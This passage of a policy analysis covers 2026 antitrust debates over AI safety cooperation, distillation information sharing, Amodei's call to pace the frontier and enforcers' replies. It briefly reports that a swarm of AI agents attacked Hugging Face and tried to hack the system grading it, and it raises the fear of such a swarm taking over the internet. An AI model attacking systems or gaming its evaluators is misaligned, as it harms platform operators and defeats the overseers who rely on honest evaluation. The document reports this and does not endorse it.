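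Bloomberg Law, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the companies shared information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such attempts. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee in June that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

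The August 2026 Just Security article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists the kinds of data that would help: "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts". A hashed prompt is a coded fingerprint of a question that lets two companies discover they received the same question without showing each other the text. Sharing this data is useful because a copier can spread its questions over several companies' models, so that no single company sees the whole operation.

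Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, gave a safety reason for stopping distillation, which is that the student model acquires the teacher model's abilities but not its safeguards, and if its maker releases it openly, anyone can use it for cyberattacks. This is a serious argument, but the companies also have a commercial motive, since the student competes with the teacher. An enforcer who suspected that safety was a pretext would therefore have more evidence here than in an exchange of red-teaming results.

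The Forum did cite antitrust uncertainty. In his testimony, Meserole called for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Just Security quotes him as saying, more bluntly, that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

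### What Assefi said

Assefi spoke on 16 April at a Semafor conference in Washington. Semafor reported that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" but also wanted to make sure companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". He said his team talked about this every day. He declined to discuss the three companies' case, saying only that it was "something that we monitor in the AI space".

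Assefi said he was open to "creative solutions" while he heard from businesses, and that officials shouldn't be afraid to explore "nuanced new approaches to a new problem". He added that the Division had to protect its core mission, which included "cracking down on unlawful collaborations".

Assefi's invitation and his warning are compatible because they apply at different times. He was willing to listen to companies that brought him a proposal, and he warned companies already cooperating to stay within the law. The warning was more specific, because he named information-sharing and collaboration as the conduct that worried him but did not name any arrangement he would accept.

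By "creative solutions," Assefi may not have meant cooperation between rivals. Semafor introduces the phrase with a sentence about companies that invoke China in their dealmaking, so he may have been thinking partly of mergers. In the reported remarks, he discussed how to keep the American industry strong without letting companies collude, and he did not mention safety. Quoting him as open to safety cooperation therefore goes beyond what he said.

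### What a company lawyer could use

A lawyer for one of the three companies could conclude that the Division knew about the exchange, had not condemned it, and would probably agree to a meeting. But the Division said it was monitoring the matter, which left it free to act later, so the lawyer could not conclude that the exchange was lawful or that the Division had decided to leave it alone.

The 2014 joint statement on cyber threats was more useful. According to Cooley's *FTC and DOJ*, the agencies based it on an October 2000 business review letter about an electric power research institute's plan for competitors to share information on physical and cyber threats. The Justice Department had concluded that the plan would probably make security cheaper and that consumers would benefit.

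The statement fits distillation fairly well, because suspicious accounts and network addresses resemble the technical data the agencies had in mind. But a distiller can be a paying customer who breaks into nothing and uses the model's answers in a way the contract forbids. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, called on 8 April for the agencies to consider a new opinion on sharing information about distillation, so he evidently did not think the old one settled the matter.

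A week after Assefi spoke, the White House's science and technology office was more encouraging. It promised to promote wider information sharing among US developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The office does not enforce antitrust law, so its promise is better evidence of what the administration wanted than of what the Division would do.

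### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The strongest protection came from Congress in the 2015 Act, whose antitrust exemption covers companies that help each other deal with a cyber threat as well as those that only exchange information about it. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Act does not allow price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts, or the exchange of price, customer or future-planning data. The limit on customer data complicates sharing lists of suspected distillers, because those distillers are customers.

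It is debatable whether the Act covers distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that solely violates a consumer term of service, and the companies complain partly that distillers break their terms. The companies could answer that the campaigns also involve deception, and that a contract with a business user isn't a consumer contract. Just Security's view is that the Act does not cover the current AI risks. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, was more hopeful in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add distillation. Daniel's position seems more accurate, though a cautious lawyer will want more certainty.

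The Act was in force when Assefi spoke, and in early December 2026 it still is, though only until 11 December. Its recent history is messy:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original ten-year term ended and the Act lapsed |
| Late 2025 | Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal to 30 September 2026, which also covered the earlier lapse |
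| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to 11 December |

Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes the first extensions, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) describes the last. Companies that kept sharing information during the lapse in autumn 2025 got their protection back afterwards (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), but they could not have known at the time that they would.

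Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the Act until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal unless it includes a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The dispute is not about antitrust. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in how companies share information, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new groups from forming.

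### From detecting copiers to delaying models

Sharing threat information is easier to defend than a slowdown agreement, in which each company promises to limit what it sells. A company that warns a rival about a suspicious account is describing an outsider's behaviour, and both companies remain free to compete as hard as before.

Companies can move by small steps from sharing information to agreeing on a joint response. If Anthropic warns OpenAI about an account, and OpenAI checks its own records and closes the account, that is probably safe. But if all three companies promise to cut off any account that one of them reports, they have agreed not to deal with certain customers, some of whom are also their competitors, and a court might treat that as a boycott. A start-up that one company reported by mistake could lose access to three leading suppliers at once. Meserole said the Forum's members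 had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it, which is about the right place to draw the line.

The last step is a joint delay, which Just Security discusses as a plan for developers to release their strongest models only to trusted partners at first, to keep them away from distillers. If several companies have comparable models, one company achieves little by holding its model back, because the copier can use another company's. The companies would therefore have to coordinate, and the article concedes that this could look like an output restriction and be illegal per se. The effort to stop copying would then lead to a slowdown agreement, even though nobody involved wants AI development as a whole to go slower.

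In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would exempt exchanges of information about listed AI security risks, including distillation by China and three other countries, help with weapons, and loss of human control over a model. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit AI development solely to reduce those risks, but only if the companies first send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction.

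Companies would have to give notice of a delay but would not need approval. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. Even then, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop them by showing that their conduct would probably increase the risks overall. Just Security thinks these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. (The article comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on the bill.)

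That is too confident. The government would have to keep the notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn why a product was late. The bill also expressly bans price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but the ban applies only to the part about sharing information. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Sen. Adam Schiff's office lists Google among the bill's supporters. The bill does not appear to have become law.

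### Who ran the Division

The official who would receive those notices has changed more than once in 2026. Slater lost the job in February. Semafor reported that the administration forced her out after lobbyists pressed her to drop a monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. Techdirt's *MAGA’s Always Bogus “Antitrust Movement” Comes To A Screeching Halt* (2026), a fiercely critical blog post, cites press reports of quarrels with Attorney General Pam Bondi, including one over a trip to a Paris conference. Neither account mentions cooperation between AI companies.

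Assefi then took over as acting head. A day or so before his remarks, Samia (2026) reported in *DOJ Antitrust Chief Assefi and Dhillon, Department’s Civil Rights Head, Consider Leaving* that he was thinking of going into private practice. On 25 June, Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* that Assefi had been planning to step down that month and that the President was expected to nominate Adam Candeub, general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission.

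Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct oversight of the Division in late June without a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reports that several Democrats challenged Candeub's independence at his Senate hearing in August.

This turnover weakens Assefi's invitation more than his warning. Any successor can enforce the Sherman Act, on which the warning rests, but the invitation depended on his own willingness to try something new, and he ran the Division for only about ten more weeks. A business review often takes months, so even a company that began preparing a request immediately might well have received its answer from someone else. Prosecutors also have five years to bring a criminal antitrust case, so officials appointed by the next president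 could still examine what the companies did in April 2026.

Assefi may have been describing work by the Division's career staff, who stay when its leaders go. His remark that the team discussed the issue every day partly supports this reading. But Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* reports that Woodward said in September it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. If he runs the Division on that principle, the staff's views are also a poor guide to its decisions.

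Assefi's creative solutions have not been made public. In August, Just Security noted that neither agency had issued guidance on collaboration over AI security risks. The Division does not appear to have said since then whether the Forum's information sharing is lawful.

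## The request for an antitrust waiver in September 2026 and the official answers

Omeed Assefi told AI companies in April 2026 that he was open to creative solutions, but by September he no longer ran the Antitrust Division. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called on the industry to slow down and asked the government to let rivals discuss how to do it. Three days later Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called for deep suspicion of companies that make such requests while also lobbying for regulation. He appears to be the first head of a US antitrust agency to speak publicly about a slowdown agreement among AI developers.

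### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

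His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

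Only the step about coordination between developers raises an antitrust problem. A developer can decide on its own to let evaluators into its offices, and the Sherman Act does not govern diplomacy. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support".

The support he had in mind was an antitrust waiver. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without the discussions themselves becoming a legal problem. Governments would have to permit the talks but not take part in them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also thought government mediation would help.

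Pacing, as he defined it, lets companies keep training models, provided they take enough time to make them safe and outside evaluators confirm it, so he was not asking for permission to stop. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Even so, this was a bigger request than Anthropic had made in June 2023, when it asked regulators to "issue guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Asking for a waiver instead of guidance comes close to conceding that the conduct might otherwise be illegal.

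How narrow the waiver would have been depends on whether it covered more than discussions between the companies. Section 1 forbids only agreements, but a jury can infer one from what rivals told each other about their plans. If the waiver covered only the discussions, the companies would again risk antitrust liability as soon as they acted together on what they had discussed. If it also covered the resulting agreements, it would protect limits on how fast each company improves its products, which few enforcers would consider narrow.

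Press accounts differ on the same point. Godoy wrote that Amodei wanted rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace. Three weeks later, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have asked for more in private than Amodei did in his essay, or Law360 may have judged the same request differently.

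### OpenAI would not wait

Almost at once, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to give evaluators the same access, as Constantin reported. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right".

Amodei wanted the waiver before certain conversations took place, but Altman was willing to go ahead under existing law. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan.

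Whether Altman was being sensible or reckless depends on what the companies were doing. If they were comparing test results or drafting a common test, he was probably right that they needed no waiver. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues along these lines. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, holds that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But if the companies were discussing how long to hold back their next models, Lehane had just told any potential plaintiff who was involved and roughly when it began. (Subscribers sued within days, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) recounts.)

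Lehane's statement was also awkward for Anthropic, because it meant that the company had been working with two rivals for weeks before its chief executive publicly asked for permission. That doesn't prove the work was unlawful, since Amodei wanted the waiver for certain conversations and the earlier work may have been ordinary cooperation that didn't need one.

According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI called on 21 September for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI. Standards that governments adopt and impose carry much less antitrust risk than limits the developers negotiate among themselves. OpenAI therefore also stood to benefit from government action, though it did not make its own safety work conditional on it.

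### Ferguson at Georgetown

At an event at Georgetown University on 15 September, Ferguson said that when companies come to Washington for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if they wanted an exemption as well.

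Godoy, who reported the remarks for Reuters, called them the first public indication of how the Trump administration viewed Amodei's pitch. But Ferguson said he was expressing a personal opinion and that President Trump would set federal AI policy. Ferguson did not name Anthropic, and he did not commit the FTC to bringing a case or to opposing a waiver if the White House supported one.

The argument can be set out in four parts:

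1. Regulation makes it harder for new companies to enter the market.
2. An exemption lets the existing companies stop competing with one another.
3. Companies that obtain both are protected from newcomers and from their present rivals.
4. AI companies are asking for both, so there is reason to doubt that safety is what they are after.

Ferguson left the premise about rivalry unspoken, but the argument needs it. The combination matters because neither favour is worth as much without the other:

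| | No exemption | Exemption for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| **No new regulation** | Leaders compete with each other and with newcomers | Leaders compete with newcomers |
| **Regulation that deters newcomers** | Leaders compete with each other | Leaders face little competition |

This is sound economics, because a cartel usually breaks down when outsiders can enter the market and sell what its members are holding back. Members therefore have good reason to want barriers to entry. An exemption without regulation would serve the leading developers poorly, since a newcomer could overtake them while they waited.

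### Does regulation keep newcomers out?

By the summer, the leading developers had proposed different schemes, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to existing bodies. Amodei wanted a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model's release. He had made his case in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body with government oversight, modeled on the stockbrokers' regulator. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

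All of them targeted only the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model would have little to fear. Ferguson's premise seems more plausible for companies that want to become frontier developers themselves, which are the ones that threaten the current leaders. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams. A challenger would have to hire its own before releasing its first frontier model.

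However, the same rules would also bind the leading companies. An agency with the power to block a release would probably use it first on the most capable model, which by definition comes from one of those companies. The premise is true but incomplete. Whether the rules would help or hurt the leaders overall depends on their details, which Ferguson did not discuss.

### Does an exemption end rivalry?

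Whether the premise about rivalry holds depends on what the exemption covers. Four companies that tell each other about accidents still compete on price, quality and speed. If the exemption covers limits on the pace of progress, they give up much of that competition.

Ferguson had more or less explained why in August, when he told the Technology Policy Institute's Aspen Forum that competition among developers of large language models was "pretty ferocious". As evidence, he said companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were releasing models almost every week (Casper, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). If those companies agreed to slow down, they would restrict the frequent releases that had reassured him. His premise is therefore a strong argument against the limits in Amodei's second step, but a weak one against a waiver for exchanging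 safety information.

### Would a sincere company ask for the same things?

The weakest part of the argument is inferring the companies' motive from their request, because a sincere group would make the same two requests as a would-be cartel. Suppose four developers really do believe that the next generation of models is dangerous. If they slow down and a fifth company doesn't, a less careful developer will build the dangerous model anyway, so they need rules that bind everyone. Legislation takes time, and if they think they have only six to twelve months, they also need permission to coordinate until it passes.

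Suppose an enforcer starts with even odds that a developer is sincere. If nine in ten developers would ask for both regulation and an exemption, whether sincere or not, the request should leave the odds unchanged. If sincere developers were only half as likely as insincere ones to ask for both, the request would move the odds to two to one against sincerity.

Sincere developers may be less likely to ask for both an antitrust exemption and a law that sets the pace for the whole industry. Such a law makes the exemption unnecessary, so a company that still wants to negotiate with its rivals once the law is in force needs another reason. This is an argument for ending the exemption when the law takes effect, but it doesn't justify treating every company that asks for both as a fraud.

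Enforcers could learn more about the companies' motives by offering conditions that would undermine a cartel but that a company trying only to prevent an accident should find tolerable. They could require an official at every meeting, let any frontier developer join, and forbid discussion of prices or customers. They could also read the companies' internal documents, as Commissioner Meador had suggested for other doubtful claims.

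Anthropic had something to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can start a race to the bottom. But he observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had made a profit in two consecutive quarters while beating OpenAI. Karpf makes this point even while assuming that Amodei's concern is genuine.

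In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that no company would lose ground by being careful while its rivals were not, which is the usual reason for acting together. But members of a cartel would describe its benefits in the same way, so the passage gives the sceptics some support. In his November essay, Amodei replied to the general suspicion by writing that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. That is relevant evidence, but it is the company's own account.

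### Motive and effect

Even if Ferguson was right about the companies' motives, that would not prove that the waiver would do more harm than good. In *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918), an early rule-of-reason case, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that courts consider the parties' intent because it helps them interpret the facts and predict the consequences, not because "a good intention will save an otherwise objectionable regulation or the reverse".

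Sincere concern about safety doesn't reduce the harm a pause does to customers, who lose the same amount by waiting an extra year for a better model whether the developers were frightened or greedy. The motive also makes no difference to whether a pause prevents a disaster. Ferguson's suspicion is therefore a good reason to examine a waiver closely, but it can't replace the examination.

Some critics of the companies evidently think that talks between rivals can be useful even when the rivals can't be trusted. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Ferguson might agree that such talks can be useful, but he gave no indication either way in his remarks at Georgetown.

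### A better waiver than the one Amodei described

Congress could pass a two-year exemption that let any frontier developer join the talks and required an official to attend them. The companies could delay a model only with the official's approval, and the official could end the delay at any time. Ferguson's argument would have much less force against this law, because the leading companies could not exclude a newcomer from the talks and the government would decide whether the companies could stop competing for a while.

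Some of the objection would remain. Two years is a long time in a field where companies overtake one another every few weeks, and the delay alone might keep the leading company ahead. Congress may also extend the expiry date, as it often does with temporary laws such as the cybersecurity act of 2015. An official who depends on the developers for technical information could easily come to share their views. These serious design problems would justify strict conditions.

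But Amodei had not asked for such a law. The waiver Constantin describes would cover talks on a limited subject, and governments would only have to permit them. Amodei welcomed mediation but did not insist on it. That is the weakest part of his request, because an enforcer who doubts the companies' motives has little reason to let them talk without a mediator. The bill from Senators Schiff and Banks was somewhat stricter because it required companies to give notice of a delay, though not to get approval. Ferguson had a fairly strong case against the actual request, but a much weaker one against the best exemption Congress could write.

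### Ferguson's record on competition and safety

In August, Ferguson had told the Aspen audience that he saw the main dangers to competition in chips, power and construction, where existing monopolies might squeeze the AI developers that depend on them, or a company might buy up rivals until it controlled part of the supply chain. When the interviewer pressed him on whether four or five big developers were enough, he declined to give a number. He said only that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, which he took as a good sign.

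A month later he was worried about the developers themselves. The two views are consistent, because in August he was describing the market as he found it and in September the market he thought the companies wanted. His August remark about falling costs also helps explain the later one. If newcomers can build competitive models cheaply, the leaders could not sustain a slowdown for long unless something kept newcomers out, as regulation might. By the same reasoning, an exemption without regulation should have worried him less, though he didn't say so.

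Ferguson already distrusted companies that coordinate to protect people. At Aspen he defended the FTC's inquiry into content moderation, which he had opened in February 2025 to investigate what he called censorship by technology platforms. Platforms usually say they remove posts to keep users safe. In June 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic only on condition that it not join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. Advertisers had long coordinated on where to advertise in the name of "brand safety", which means keeping their advertisements away from offensive material.

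These cases make his reaction at Georgetown less surprising, but they are a poor guide to what he would do about AI. He accused the platforms and advertisers of suppressing political opinions. Brand safety protects a company's reputation, whereas Amodei was worried about attacks on the whole internet. Someone could consistently reject brand safety as a reason for rivals to act together and still accept preventing such attacks as one. His 2024 dissent from the withdrawal of the collaboration guidelines doesn't show sympathy for joint safety work either, since he objected only to the timing.

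He also showed some concern about harm from AI. Around the end of September, the FTC confirmed a broad investigation of several AI companies. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) describes it as a search for deception or harm to consumers. The agency can pursue such harms company by company under consumer protection law, without any agreement among the companies, so the investigation is consistent with opposing a waiver.

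### Congress and the White House

Ferguson is the only named official in this episode who enforces competition law. The others matter for different reasons:

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Enforces competition law? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman | 15 September | Yes, though he spoke personally | Companies that want both regulation and an exemption |
| Two Republican senators | 15 September | No, but Congress can grant an exemption | Exemptions for AI companies |
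| Lina Khan, former FTC chair | 4 October | No longer | Self-policing and the need for legislation |
| "Trump Admin", in Law360's headline | 7 October | Unclear | The exemption |
| David Sacks, adviser to the President | August, and again after Amodei's November plan | No | Regulation |

On the day Ferguson spoke, two Senate Republicans objected to antitrust exemptions meant to help AI companies discuss safety (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). Their view arguably matters more than his, because only Congress can grant an exemption. But Republicans were divided, since one of them, Banks, had introduced the exemption bill with the Democrat Schiff in July.

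On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. Congress treats that bill as one it must pass, which makes it a useful place to put measures that might fail on their own. The effort began before Amodei published his essay, so it was not a response to him. It shows that the idea had support in the Senate when few people outside were paying attention. The exemption does not appear to have become law by early December.

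On 7 October Law360 reported that the Trump administration had called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging". In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company, so the phrase sums up Ferguson's argument. Law360's headline attributes it to the administration and not to a person. It could have come from an enforcer or from a political adviser, and these would carry very different weight. Until the speaker is identified, the remark is evidence of the mood in Washington and shouldn't be cited as the position of the FTC or the Antitrust Division. Unless the remark came from the Division, the Division does not appear to have answered Amodei.

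### The White House accord and Khan's reply

President Trump took a different approach from both Amodei and Ferguson. On 29 September the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on how they would police themselves. Trump stressed that the industry would be "self-policing". When asked whether the accord was binding, he said it was "morally" binding.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators. Each company can admit evaluators regardless of what the others do, so a promise to admit them carries little antitrust risk and needs no waiver. A promise to slow down would carry more risk, as the oil companies' case from the 1930s shows. The accord therefore need not mean that the administration had softened its position, even though the President had brought competitors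 together and encouraged them to make common promises about safety.

Khan responded to the accord on ABC's *This Week* on 4 October. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she said. She recalled that a decade earlier, social media companies had claimed existing laws no longer suited their technology and had offered to police themselves instead. She said it would be "an enormous mistake" to repeat this with advanced AI. She wanted Congress to legislate, as it had for railroads, medicines and nuclear power.

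Khan was talking about the accord, so her remarks apply only indirectly to the waiver. She would very probably have opposed an exemption that let developers decide among themselves how fast to go, because that would be a kind of self-regulation. Ferguson would have opposed it too, but for different reasons. He saw new regulation as part of the companies' scheme, whereas Khan saw it as the remedy. Her view implies that the government should refuse the exemption and pass the rules, while his implies that it should be wary of both.

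Khan also questioned whether Ferguson was free to act on his opinions. According to ABC News, she said he had stated very plainly that Trump alone decides what the FTC does. Khan is a political opponent and was explaining why she distrusted Ferguson's investigation of the AI companies, so she had a reason to put it strongly. But her account agrees with Ferguson's own remark at Georgetown about who sets AI policy. A developer that wanted to change the FTC's position would do better to persuade the President than the chairman.

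### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, which outlined a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He repeated that he opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

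None of the five principles is an antitrust exemption, and a law of this kind would make one less necessary, since developers would not need to agree on a pace if Congress set it. The plan would therefore avoid the exemption that had alarmed Ferguson, but it asked for more regulation, which had also alarmed him.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, attacked that half. Axios reported in December that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. He had raised a different objection in August, before Amodei asked for a waiver, when he wrote that a regulator for AI would be "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), after the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. He argued that models would pile up waiting for approval and the United States would fall behind China, which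 would not accept the same constraints.

Sacks's two objections are harder to reconcile than they seem. A rule can slow every developer and still favour the leaders, if they can bear the cost and newcomers can't. But the more a rule holds back the leading companies, the less it seems to favour them. The wait of 60 to 90 days, for example, would first delay the company with the strongest model, so it would be odd for that company to lobby for it out of self-interest. It would also delay any rival that hoped to catch up by the same method, so the leader might keep its place. Sacks's charge is plausible, but he would need to show which of these effects is larger.

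He does not enforce competition law, and he was not discussing cooperation between rivals in either case. His comments are sometimes a useful guide to what the White House will support, and on that question they are consistent with Trump's. The President had dismissed calls for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

By early December, no official who had criticised the exemption appears to have softened. Change is most likely to come from Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton reports that their leaders have joined the calls for a bill on AI, but such a bill might not include an antitrust exemption, which many Democrats would distrust as much as Khan does. A bill that simply orders developers to slow down would avoid the dispute over an exemption, but it would still need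 Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

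## British and European officials, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers also sell their models in Britain and the European Union, so an antitrust exemption from Congress would not remove the legal risk of a slowdown agreement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission could still investigate, and each can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Neither the British nor the EU competition authority appears to have said outright whether rival AI developers may cooperate on safety. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, came closest in September 2026, when she seems to have argued that competition makes AI less risky. But in 2023 both authorities published detailed guidance on when rivals may cooperate to protect the environment. That guidance is more permissive than anything American enforcers have offered, and parts of it would apply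 fairly well to cooperation on AI safety.

### The joint statement of July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, and Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, signed a common position on AI with Khan and Kanter. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, named three main risks:

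- A few companies may control the chips, computing power, data and expertise that others need to build foundation models, the large general models that underlie most AI products.
- Big digital companies may extend the power they already have into AI, for example by controlling how it reaches customers.
- Partnerships and investments may let major companies "undermine or coopt competitive threats".

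The four officials listed collusion later in the text, among "other" risks. They worried that algorithms could let competitors share sensitive information, fix prices or "collude on other terms or business strategies". Khan had raised the same concern about pricing software. It applies to any company that uses AI and has little to do with agreements among the companies that build AI.

The officials did not mention safety cooperation or use the word "safety" in their statement. The risk they described about partnerships also covers "other connections between firms", which could include a body like the Frontier Model Forum. But they were worried about a large company neutralising a challenger, and exchanging red-teaming results doesn't do that unless the challenger is left out.

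They also wrote that AI products should work with one another, and that "any claims that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy and security will be closely scrutinized". This is a warning against using privacy and security as a pretext. Like Slater's warning a year later, it concerns companies that shut rivals out, not companies that cooperate with them.

The signatories kept their decisions "sovereign and independent", so the statement does not commit any of them to a view on a particular agreement. By February 2025, Cardell was the only signatory still in office.

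### The CMA's reports and the push for growth

When the CMA opened its review of foundation models in May 2023, it listed safety among the important issues AI raises but left it to the government and other regulators. The review would cover competition and consumer protection. The CMA's reports are therefore unlikely to include a view on joint safety tests, and people who quote them on that subject overstate what they cover.

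The first report, in September 2023, proposed a set of principles for a healthy market, and Cardell warned that a few companies might come to dominate it. By the time of its update in April 2024, the CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Cardell presented the findings at the American Bar Association's conference in Washington, the day before Khan's remark there about collusion. She said that the CMA had begun the work curious and now had "real concerns". The joint statement repeated these three concerns in July.

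The update's six principles were access, diversity, choice, fair dealing, transparency and accountability. The CMA wrote them mainly with powerful individual companies in mind, but they give some idea of how the CMA might assess a shared safety test. Under the transparency principle, customers should know a model's risks and limitations, and published test results would help them. Under the diversity principle, the market should have room for both open and closed models. A test that no openly released model could pass would conflict with the diversity principle, even if the companies that wrote the test were sincere.

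In 2024 and early 2025 the CMA examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and concluded that it had no power to review any of them as mergers. It reached these decisions under merger law, so they don't show how it would treat agreements between independent developers.

In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. That May the government gave the authority a non-binding "strategic steer" to support economic growth and investment. The steer made growth the main theme, though the CMA had already mentioned it when announcing the joint statement as a way to "unlock the opportunity, growth and innovation" that AI could bring.

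Some AI companies may have read this as a sign of leniency, and for mergers they were probably right. The steer, like the White House's Action Plan, gives little support to a slowdown agreement, because an agreement to delay products is hard to present as a contribution to growth. Cardell's promise to make the CMA's work faster and more predictable and to deal more directly with businesses was more useful to a cautious developer, which could reasonably cite it when asking whether it may share incident reports. The CMA does not appear to have commented on the slowdown proposals of 2026.

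### Vestager, commissioner for competition and for digital policy

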